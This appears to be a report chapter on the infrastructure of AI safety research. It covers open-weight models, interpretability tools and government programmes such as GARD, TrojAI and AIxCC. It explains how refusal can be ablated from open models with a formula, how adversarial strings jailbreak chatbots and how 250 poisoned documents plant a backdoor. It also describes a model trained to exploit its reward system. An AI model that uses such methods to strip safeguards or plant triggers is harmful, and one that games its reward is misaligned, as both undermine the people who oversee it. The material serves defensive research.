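Three families of fully open models show how differently such projects are funded. The table estimates their training compute with the formula used earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens.

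| Model | Year | Largest version | Training tokens | Operations | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 2023 | 12 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2 × 10²² | Stability AI donated the computing power |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up and funded |
| Apertus | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Swiss public funds |

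EleutherAI built Pythia for research on how models learn. It trained models of eight sizes on the same texts in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. This lets researchers compare small and large models without differences in training data. The data later became harder to get because it included Books3, a collection of pirated books that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Developers who publish their training data take on more legal risk than those who keep it secret, because copyright holders can more easily find their work in it.

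Ai2's OLMo models are more capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite being almost 90 times smaller, though this doesn't make the two models equally capable. Stanford HAI credits the result entirely to careful selection of the training data, which seems to overstate the data's role because Ai2 also extended the model's reinforcement learning. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia pledged a combined $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science.

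Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on texts in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages. Training Apertus took by far the most computing of the three, but only about an eightieth of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developers disagree about how much they must publish before a model counts as fully open. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, uses the term "360-open" for the strictest standard of openness. The paper classes GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen as open-weight, a weaker standard.

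### Open weights from companies

The main companies releasing open models are Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but releases a smaller family called Gemma. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. It gave researchers access to gpt-oss's raw chain of thought, and said it hadn't trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. This helps researchers study whether a company could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning.

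In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured which open models people download from Hugging Face. Four of the nine authors worked there, which gave the team access to the site's internal records for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

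| Developer's location | Share since 2020 | Share for models created August 2024 – August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek had 9.6% of the recent downloads and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but none of them was among the top ten developers for the recent models.

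The national shares are less informative than they look, because more than half of the recent downloads have no country. The largest single developer, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. A download of its copy of a Qwen model counts toward an online group instead of China. China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points, so counting the repackaged models differently could easily widen or reverse that lead.

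Companies' share of model downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while universities stayed at about 9% and nonprofits at about 5%. Over the same period, the share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79% to 40%, so the open models people choose have become less useful for tracing model behaviour to its causes.

### The models in research papers

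Most people who download a model aren't researchers, so download counts are a poor measure of what scientists study. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) instead read up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each of eight families of open models. They found 258 cases from 2019 to 2024 in which the work needed the weights.

| Model family | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed the weights |
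| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 100 | 66 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 100 | 58 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 100 | 49 |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen and Qwen 1.5 (Alibaba) | 46 | 17 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 11 | 6 |

(A few papers used more than one family, so there were 242 different papers.)

Because the table includes at most 100 papers per family, it can't show which families were most popular. It does show that researchers were still using GPT-2 heavily, even though it is tiny by current standards. Almost 90% of the papers had an academic author, about half had a company author, and about 35% had both. Companies therefore also use one another's open models a good deal.

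Miller and colleagues also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of them, the researchers only sent prompts and read the answers. Researchers who used open models also retrained them, examined their internals, compressed them or combined them with other models. Prompting is enough for many safety tests, but it can't replace these other methods.

The study covers language models in general, so it doesn't show which ones safety researchers prefer. Two interpretability papers give some idea. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), on how models' safety behaviour is tied to the language of a conversation, used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on why models miscount letters, used models from the same three families with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Its models were all downloaded from Hugging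 Face and run on one kind of GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. A 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it fits easily in that memory.

All three model families date from 2024, and each comes from a company that withholds its training data. Two papers are a very small sample, but researchers often keep using old models because earlier papers used them and the tools to study them already exist. The results may not hold for the models people use now.

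### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers would like each neuron in a model to stand for one thing, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones, such as legal language and cooking. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them again. It takes a model's activations at one point, *x*, and rewrites them as a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

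*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction in the model's activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* |*fᵢ*|

The first part penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly, and the second part penalises it for using many features. Suppose λ is 0.1. If the autoencoder rebuilds *x* with an error of 0.5, using two features with values 1 and 2, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If it uses 20 features with values of 0.5, it might get the error down to 0.1, but the total rises to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Training therefore favours the short description. (The columns of *W*_d have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns.)

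The autoencoder learns features without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common, or use a language model to guess. To test the guess, they can increase or remove the feature and see whether the behaviour of the model being studied changes as expected.

Barez and colleagues point out that the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes from decades of academic work on sparse coding. In December 2022, researchers at Conjecture, a London company, suggested using sparse coding to separate the concepts in language models. Two groups showed in 2023 that this worked. In September, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked through EleutherAI, MATS and other small organisations,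 and tested the method on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. About three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and Arabic script.

So an open model let a team with little money reach much the same result as a frontier company at about the same time. The companies pulled ahead when the method needed more computing power. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI extracted 16 million from GPT-4. Outsiders couldn't repeat these results because the models were closed.

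In mid-2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Making them took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A university team with eight H100 GPUs would have needed about seven months. The release saves researchers from repeating that work. *When Safety Speaks a Language* needed 60 newly trained autoencoders to cover every layer of Llama and Qwen, but could use downloaded ones for all 42 layers of Gemma.

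Outsiders also used Gemma Scope to show the limits of sparse autoencoders. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published *AxBench*, which compared ways of detecting concepts in Gemma 2 and steering the model towards them. Simple alternatives beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks, and prompting steered the model best.

In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using autoencoders to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The team compared them with the simplest method, a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and uses the weighted sum as a score. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that it hadn't seen in training. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on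 chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority.

However, a linear probe has an unfair advantage in these comparisons, because the researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, partly with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth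 had only API access and failed. There were too few teams to show how much each kind of access helped, but the result suggests that a tool can be useful even if it performs worse than a probe in direct comparisons.

Work on the method has continued, and DeepMind released a larger Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never activate, and others duplicate one another. A general feature can fail to activate on examples that a more specific one has taken over. The features can also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI found in 2025 that two large autoencoders trained on the same Llama activations shared only about 30% of their features, so researchers should be cautious about treating any one list of features as the set of concepts the model uses.

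Newer versions of these autoencoders change the training objective. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used autoencoders that drop the penalty on feature values and keep only the largest values in each batch of text. Other versions, called transcoders, predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its activations.

### Shared tools

Transcoders are the basis of circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The aim is to follow a model's reasoning from the prompt to the answer:

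1. Train transcoders to imitate parts of the model using readable features.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and delete the weak links.
4. Change some of the features in the original model to test whether the remaining diagram is right.

When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a diagram of the model's internal steps led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. After the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The method gave Anthropic useful insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words more than others.

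Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source version of Anthropic's circuit-tracing method with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse models' features. Anthropic released it in May 2025, and it worked on small Gemma and Llama models. Academics can therefore use the method on other companies' models, but still not on Claude.

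Governments also produce tools. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, which specialises in such software. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that sets out what the model does with each one, and a scorer that marks the result. The solver might send a single prompt, or let an agent use tools for hours on an isolated computer. The model is a separate setting, so a researcher can run the same test on a closed model and an open one. Researchers can also share the full log with anyone who doubts the score. METR has been moving its tests to Inspect. A shared format makes it easier to repeat another group's work, but a bug in Inspect could affect many groups' results.

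Other tools started with individuals. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used TransformerLens, a library for examining and editing a model's activations. Neel Nanda wrote it as an independent researcher before he joined DeepMind. Volunteers have since taken over much of the maintenance, which universities seldom reward.

Companies also share filters that check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the record of a meeting at Columbia University on openness and safety, lists Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's Aegis, all with downloadable weights. Nvidia built Aegis on Llama Guard, under Meta's licence. A small company can use these filters instead of building its own. IBM transferred its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which researchers use to test attacks and defences, to an independent foundation.

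### Meta's change of course

Researchers who depend on companies' open models are affected when those companies change strategy. Meta was the main Western supplier of open models for years. After falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, it turned to closed models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* dates the change to the reorganisation that created Meta Superintelligence Labs.

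On 10 August 2026 Meta partly reversed course and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under a licence with fewer conditions than Llama's. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its latest large model. It is unclear whether a more powerful model, known inside the company as Watermelon, will be open.

Muse Glimmer suits academics who have little hardware. It normally needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta compressed it to under 20 by storing each parameter in about four bits, so it runs on one consumer GPU. However, Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer* explains that Meta trained Glimmer largely on the outputs of its bigger Muse Spark model. If Glimmer behaves oddly, the cause may lie in Spark, and researchers would need Spark's weights, and ideally its training data, to find out.

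When Meta stopped releasing new Llama models openly, researchers could still use the old weights, but they lost a supply of newer models from the same family on which to check whether earlier findings still held. Alibaba and Google release similar models, which limits the loss, but either company could make the same choice as Meta. Fully open models from Ai2 and the Swiss universities are less affected by commercial strategy, though they depend on donors and governments.

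### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most open models reach researchers through Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, $11.9 billion of that is for the company itself and about $1 billion is in shares to keep its staff.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run best on its own hardware. This would change little for most academics, because they already use Nvidia GPUs. It would matter more to a university that had bought cheaper chips from another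 company.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia expects the Hugging Face deal to close in the first half of 2027.

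Huang resigned in November 2026, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) described worries that Nvidia would lose interest in open models. Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026) reported that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after input from the US government convinced it that he posed no national security risk. The episode shows how much a research resource can depend on one executive.

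Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep the site open. It has less reason to preserve things that only researchers want, such as old checkpoints and rarely used datasets, which cost money to store. Universities could reduce the risk of losing them by keeping copies of the models and data that published studies depend on.

### The dispute over open weights

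A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, and can't suspend someone who misuses them. Users can also remove the safeguards. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed how easily in a 2024 study of 13 open chat models, which began as a MATS project. They averaged each model's activations on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. This gave a direction, *r*, that controlled whether the model refused. They then removed that direction from every activation *x*:

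*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

The models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. The study showed researchers how fragile safety training is, but it also gave everyone else an easy way to undo that training. People now share versions of popular models with refusal removed.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should decide how open to make a model based on evidence of its safety and the risks in its context, rather than treat openness as a goal in itself. Safer models could be fully downloadable, while models with credible potential for misuse would have restricted access. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the amount of testing should match the risk.

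Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a letter in July 2026 against broad limits on open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* summarises their case that open models increase competition and give universities and small firms access to advanced AI. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of released weights, but preferred targeted safeguards to general restrictions. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products based on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, though their argument may still be right.

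The better safety argument for open models is that they help defensive research. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd characters that made the models answer harmful questions. The same strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed chatbots. Criminals could have made the same discovery and kept it secret, but the researchers reported it, so the companies could work on a defence.

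Open weights also let researchers look for safeguards that keep working after people download a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered texts about dangerous biology. The models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering wouldn't stop a criminal who already had the right documents or a search tool. A model this small also couldn't have helped much with a weapon even without filtering, so the study leaves open whether filtering would work on a frontier model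 that could deduce the missing facts.

Developers can test the worst case before they release a model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than existing open models, so OpenAI judged that releasing the weights would add little danger. The comparison is reasonable, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so the same reasoning can justify a series of small increases in danger that add up to a large one.

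Restrictions on the most capable models would probably harm safety research less than the industry letter implies. Academics do much of their interpretability work on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which give criminals little beyond what they can already download. The restrictions would hinder studies of behaviour that appears only in very capable models, such as recognising a test or planning over many days. Companies could let approved researchers examine those models' weights on company computers, as OpenAI is beginning to do with Goodfire. This would work best if someone other than the company chose the researchers, so that they needn't worry about being invited back.

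## Government programmes that join universities and companies

Academics who want to study a company's model usually need the company's permission, and often its money or computers. Government research programmes can reduce this dependence. A public agency chooses a problem, pays universities and companies to work on it, and has someone else test the results. These programmes have given researchers free software and thousands of test models. They have been less useful for research on frontier models, because the agencies don't own those models either.

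### How the work is divided

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme on defending models against inputs meant to fool them, such as stickers on a street sign. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), divided the work as follows:

1. DARPA sets the problem, the schedule and numerical targets.
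2. Several teams develop theory and defences. Universities, companies and nonprofits can all bid.
3. One other team builds software for testing the defences.
4. A government evaluator designs the tests and runs them.

An organisation that DARPA funded to develop defences couldn't also build the software for testing them, because it would have been helping to evaluate its own work. DARPA could fund a project one phase at a time, which made it easier to drop a team that did badly.

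The contract determines what becomes public. US defence policy leaves basic research unrestricted as far as possible, so DARPA expected GARD's teams to publish freely, but it kept the right to require approval for papers that might reveal how a military system performs. That right was unlikely to matter much, since the call excluded military data and attacks on military systems. Teams had to give DARPA their source code, which doesn't by itself make the code public, but DARPA also asked for testing software that other organisations could use.

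Other programmes follow this pattern more loosely.

| Programme | Main partners | Task | Who judges the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GARD | DARPA, Intel, Georgia Tech, IBM, Google Research, University of Chicago | Defend models against deceptive inputs | A government evaluator |
| TrojAI | IARPA, Arm, Peraton, SRI, Purdue, UC San Diego | Find hidden behaviours planted in models | A US standards agency and three research laboratories |
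| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA, the health research agency ARPA-H, seven finalist teams, four AI companies | Use AI to find and repair software flaws | The organisers, with a scoring formula |
| Data-poisoning study | AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute | Measure how many malicious documents an attacker needs | The researchers themselves |
| Alignment Project | AISI, other public bodies, companies, philanthropists | Pay for research on alignment | No common test |

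### Defences against deceptive inputs

GARD's teams mixed companies and universities. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor for a team with Georgia Tech. DARPA wanted defences that worked against broad classes of attack, and measured them with two scores:

share of lost accuracy restored = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement on an existing defence = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

*N* is the model's normal accuracy, and *P* is its accuracy under attack with no defence. *B* is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new one. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence raises it to 30%, and a new one raises it to 70%. The new defence restores 60 of the 80 lost points, which gives it a score of 0.75. The existing defence restores only 20 points, a third as many.

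For images, DARPA's final targets were above 0.95 on the first score and above 3 on the second. In the example, the new defence would have to raise accuracy above 86%. For sound and video, the target for the second score was 100. Even a perfect defence can score 100 only if the existing one restores no more than 1% of the lost accuracy, so DARPA must have thought the existing defences restored almost none of it.

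GARD's teams could use only published attacks. This kept the programme from producing new attacks, but it also made the tests easier than real life, where attackers can study a defence before attacking it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. GARD's testers could adapt published attacks to new scenarios, which would have caught some weak defences but probably not all.

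The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists four public tools and datasets but gives no scores against the targets. The tools are:

- Armory, the separate evaluation software, which runs a defence against known attacks in fixed scenarios so that other researchers can repeat the test
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that Armory uses
- a dataset for studying printed patterns that confuse systems for detecting objects
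- a set of sample defences from Google Research for people to practise on

IBM had published the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) before GARD began. DARPA (2021) described it as a platform that academics used to share work with one another, and said that GARD was developing it into a standard tool. ART covers attacks that fool a finished model, corrupt its training data, copy it through its answers, or reveal what it was trained on. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences in the toolbox. GARD excluded data theft and privacy, so researchers got a broader tool than the programme needed.

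### Behaviours planted in a model

A model with a trojan, also known as a backdoor, works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they usually won't reveal the trojan. This worries intelligence agencies, which often use models that someone else has trained. IARPA's TrojAI programme started in 2020 to develop ways of finding trojans in finished models, and in 2022 added research on removing them.

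The evaluators, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models for the programme and planted trojans in about half. Teams used some of these models to develop their detectors, then submitted the software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on a machine with no internet connection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that handing over the test models would have let people solve the problem by hand instead of building an automatic detector. Debugging was slow under this arrangement, because a team whose software crashed on NIST's computers had to fix it from a distance.

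The two methods that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick but works poorly on large models, where a trojan leaves only a faint trace. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave suspiciously, such as a small pattern that causes it to label every picture a stop sign. It needs much more computing than weight analysis but worked better on larger models.

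NIST scored detectors by how well they separated trojaned models from clean ones. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Four teams scored 1 in a 2024 round on language models, yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis". Much of the difference comes from the test, which had only 12 models and triggers that all worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 trojaned models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. These weaker trojans matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept an unreliable one. In an earlier round on question-answering models, unreliable triggers typically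 lowered scores by less than 0.05.

Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, or 1%, were language models, but they took up about a quarter of the storage. Although the programme had its own evaluators, NIST could start on language models only after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion parameters.

Trojan detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, because they often mistook learned shortcuts for planted triggers. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Because the detectors respond to such shortcuts, they can also help to find ordinary safety faults.

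Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is a good reason to pay several groups to try different approaches. A buyer who found a trojan in an expensive model could reduce the danger, but no team found a way to guarantee that the trojan was gone.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Attackers can plant a trojan by adding malicious documents to a model's training data. Larger models train on more text, which would make them safer if attackers had to control a fixed share of the data, but not if attackers needed only a fixed number of documents.

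AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, jointly tested how malicious training documents affect language models. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents meant to make the model produce nonsense when given a certain phrase. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

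The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the number of documents needed stays constant, the share an attacker must control halves whenever the training data doubles. Fine-tuning experiments showed a similar pattern.

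The result has important limits. Producing nonsense is easy for a model to learn and for researchers to measure, but an attacker would more likely want a model to ignore its safeguards or write insecure code, which may take more documents. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than a frontier model. An attacker must also get the documents past a company's filters, which the study didn't test. The pre-training experiments don't show that the trojan would survive a company's later safety training, though Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some attacks did, including one that made models produce useless answers when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

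Few universities could have done this alone. By the formula used earlier, training one of the largest models took about 2 × 10²² operations, which would take 73 days on a university team's eight H100 GPUs. The study needed nine such runs, or nearly two years on the same GPUs.

Anthropic published a paper on a weakness that probably affects its own models. But the weakness affects every developer that trains on public text, so the paper didn't make Anthropic look worse than its rivals. Its publication therefore doesn't show whether the company would publish a joint study that made it look worse than they do.

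### A competition to repair software

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge as a contest instead of assigning research to chosen teams. The contest was about ordinary cybersecurity rather than AI security. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs.

The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software and scored the systems on how quickly and accurately they found and repaired the flaws. The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

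| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found by chance | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected this to 63, so older articles give lower success rates. The systems also repaired 11 of the real flaws. They had improved a lot in a year, but the percentages aren't an exact measure of progress because the software and the flaws changed between rounds.

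DARPA's average of about $152 per task understates the cost of repairing a flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be proving that a flaw existed, repairing it or assessing a bug report, so one flaw could involve several tasks. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Running the seven systems in the AIxCC final cost $359,000 in computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That may still be good value, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers far more for a single flaw, but the figure excludes two years of salaries.

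Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, two South Korean universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize. Two companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their language models. The gifts were equal, so no company could use them to favour one team, and DARPA decided the winners. But the credits encouraged teams to build on the donors' products. Theori relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. DARPA required all seven systems to be open source, so a university can download Theori's code but must pay for the models or replace them.

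### After the funding ends

Public funding for a tool's development can end just as other people begin to depend on the tool. ART has survived because IBM gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, a donation described in IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox One Year Later with v1.4*. The LF AI & Data Foundation later promoted ART to its highest project level, citing steady contributions from several organisations.

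GARD's four years should have ended in late 2023, but developers were still changing ART's code in December 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. The tool still needs security fixes, as releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1, released in July 2025. Part of the software loads model files unsafely, so an attacker could use a malicious file against the researcher who is testing it.

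Armory's developers reserved the original version for GARD's own teams and directed everyone else to a rewritten one, according to a notice on Ecosyste.ms. The site shows no change to the original in more than two years. A researcher who wants to repeat a GARD test exactly may need the original, but the rewritten version is the better choice for a new project.

TrojAI left behind data more than software. NIST has published the models from the programme's rounds and about 28,000 others that it trained but didn't use. The government warns on its page for the extra models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, that some may be poorly trained. Researchers can use the collection to compare a new detector with the old ones, but it contains no recent reasoning models or agents. Adding these would take a lot of work, because someone has to train each new model and check that its trojan works. IARPA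 had also hoped that more outside researchers would take part during the programme.

After the AI Cyber Challenge's final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important open-source software and worked with its maintainers. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, so it had to help at least 20 projects to get the full amount. This rule was sensible because maintainers are often volunteers who can't cope with a flood of bug reports. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The prize has now ended, so further use depends on companies and maintainers who find the systems worth running.

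### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project gives grants for alignment research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The project's funders include British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI later added about £5.6 million and Microsoft an undisclosed amount, bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

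Researchers in any discipline can apply, and grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. The project also offers cloud computing, which many academics need as much as money. According to DIGIT, up to £5 million in computing credits was available at launch, and private investors could support startups.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About 60 succeeded, roughly one in 13, and they received an average of £450,000 each, which can pay for a small team for a couple of years. The projects are in eight countries and include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, so the money reaches people outside the usual machine learning laboratories. A second round was due to open in summer 2026.

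It's too early to judge the research. The project also has no common test like TrojAI's, and one would hardly suit work that ranges from mathematical attempts to prove that one AI system can supervise another to economic research on incentives. The choice of projects therefore matters more than it did in GARD, where a weak proposal would at least have failed a test later.

The project's expert advisers at launch included Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero, and Zico Kolter, a professor who sat on OpenAI's board. LawZero later received one of the grants, and OpenAI became a donor. Applicants therefore need to know which advisers stepped aside from which decisions. These ties don't show that either man influenced a decision, and experts without such ties are hard to find in a small field.

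### CAISI's research agreements

The American testing centre, CAISI, works with companies through agreements rather than grants or competitions. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements covered access to new models before and after release, and joint research on testing models and reducing their risks. It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

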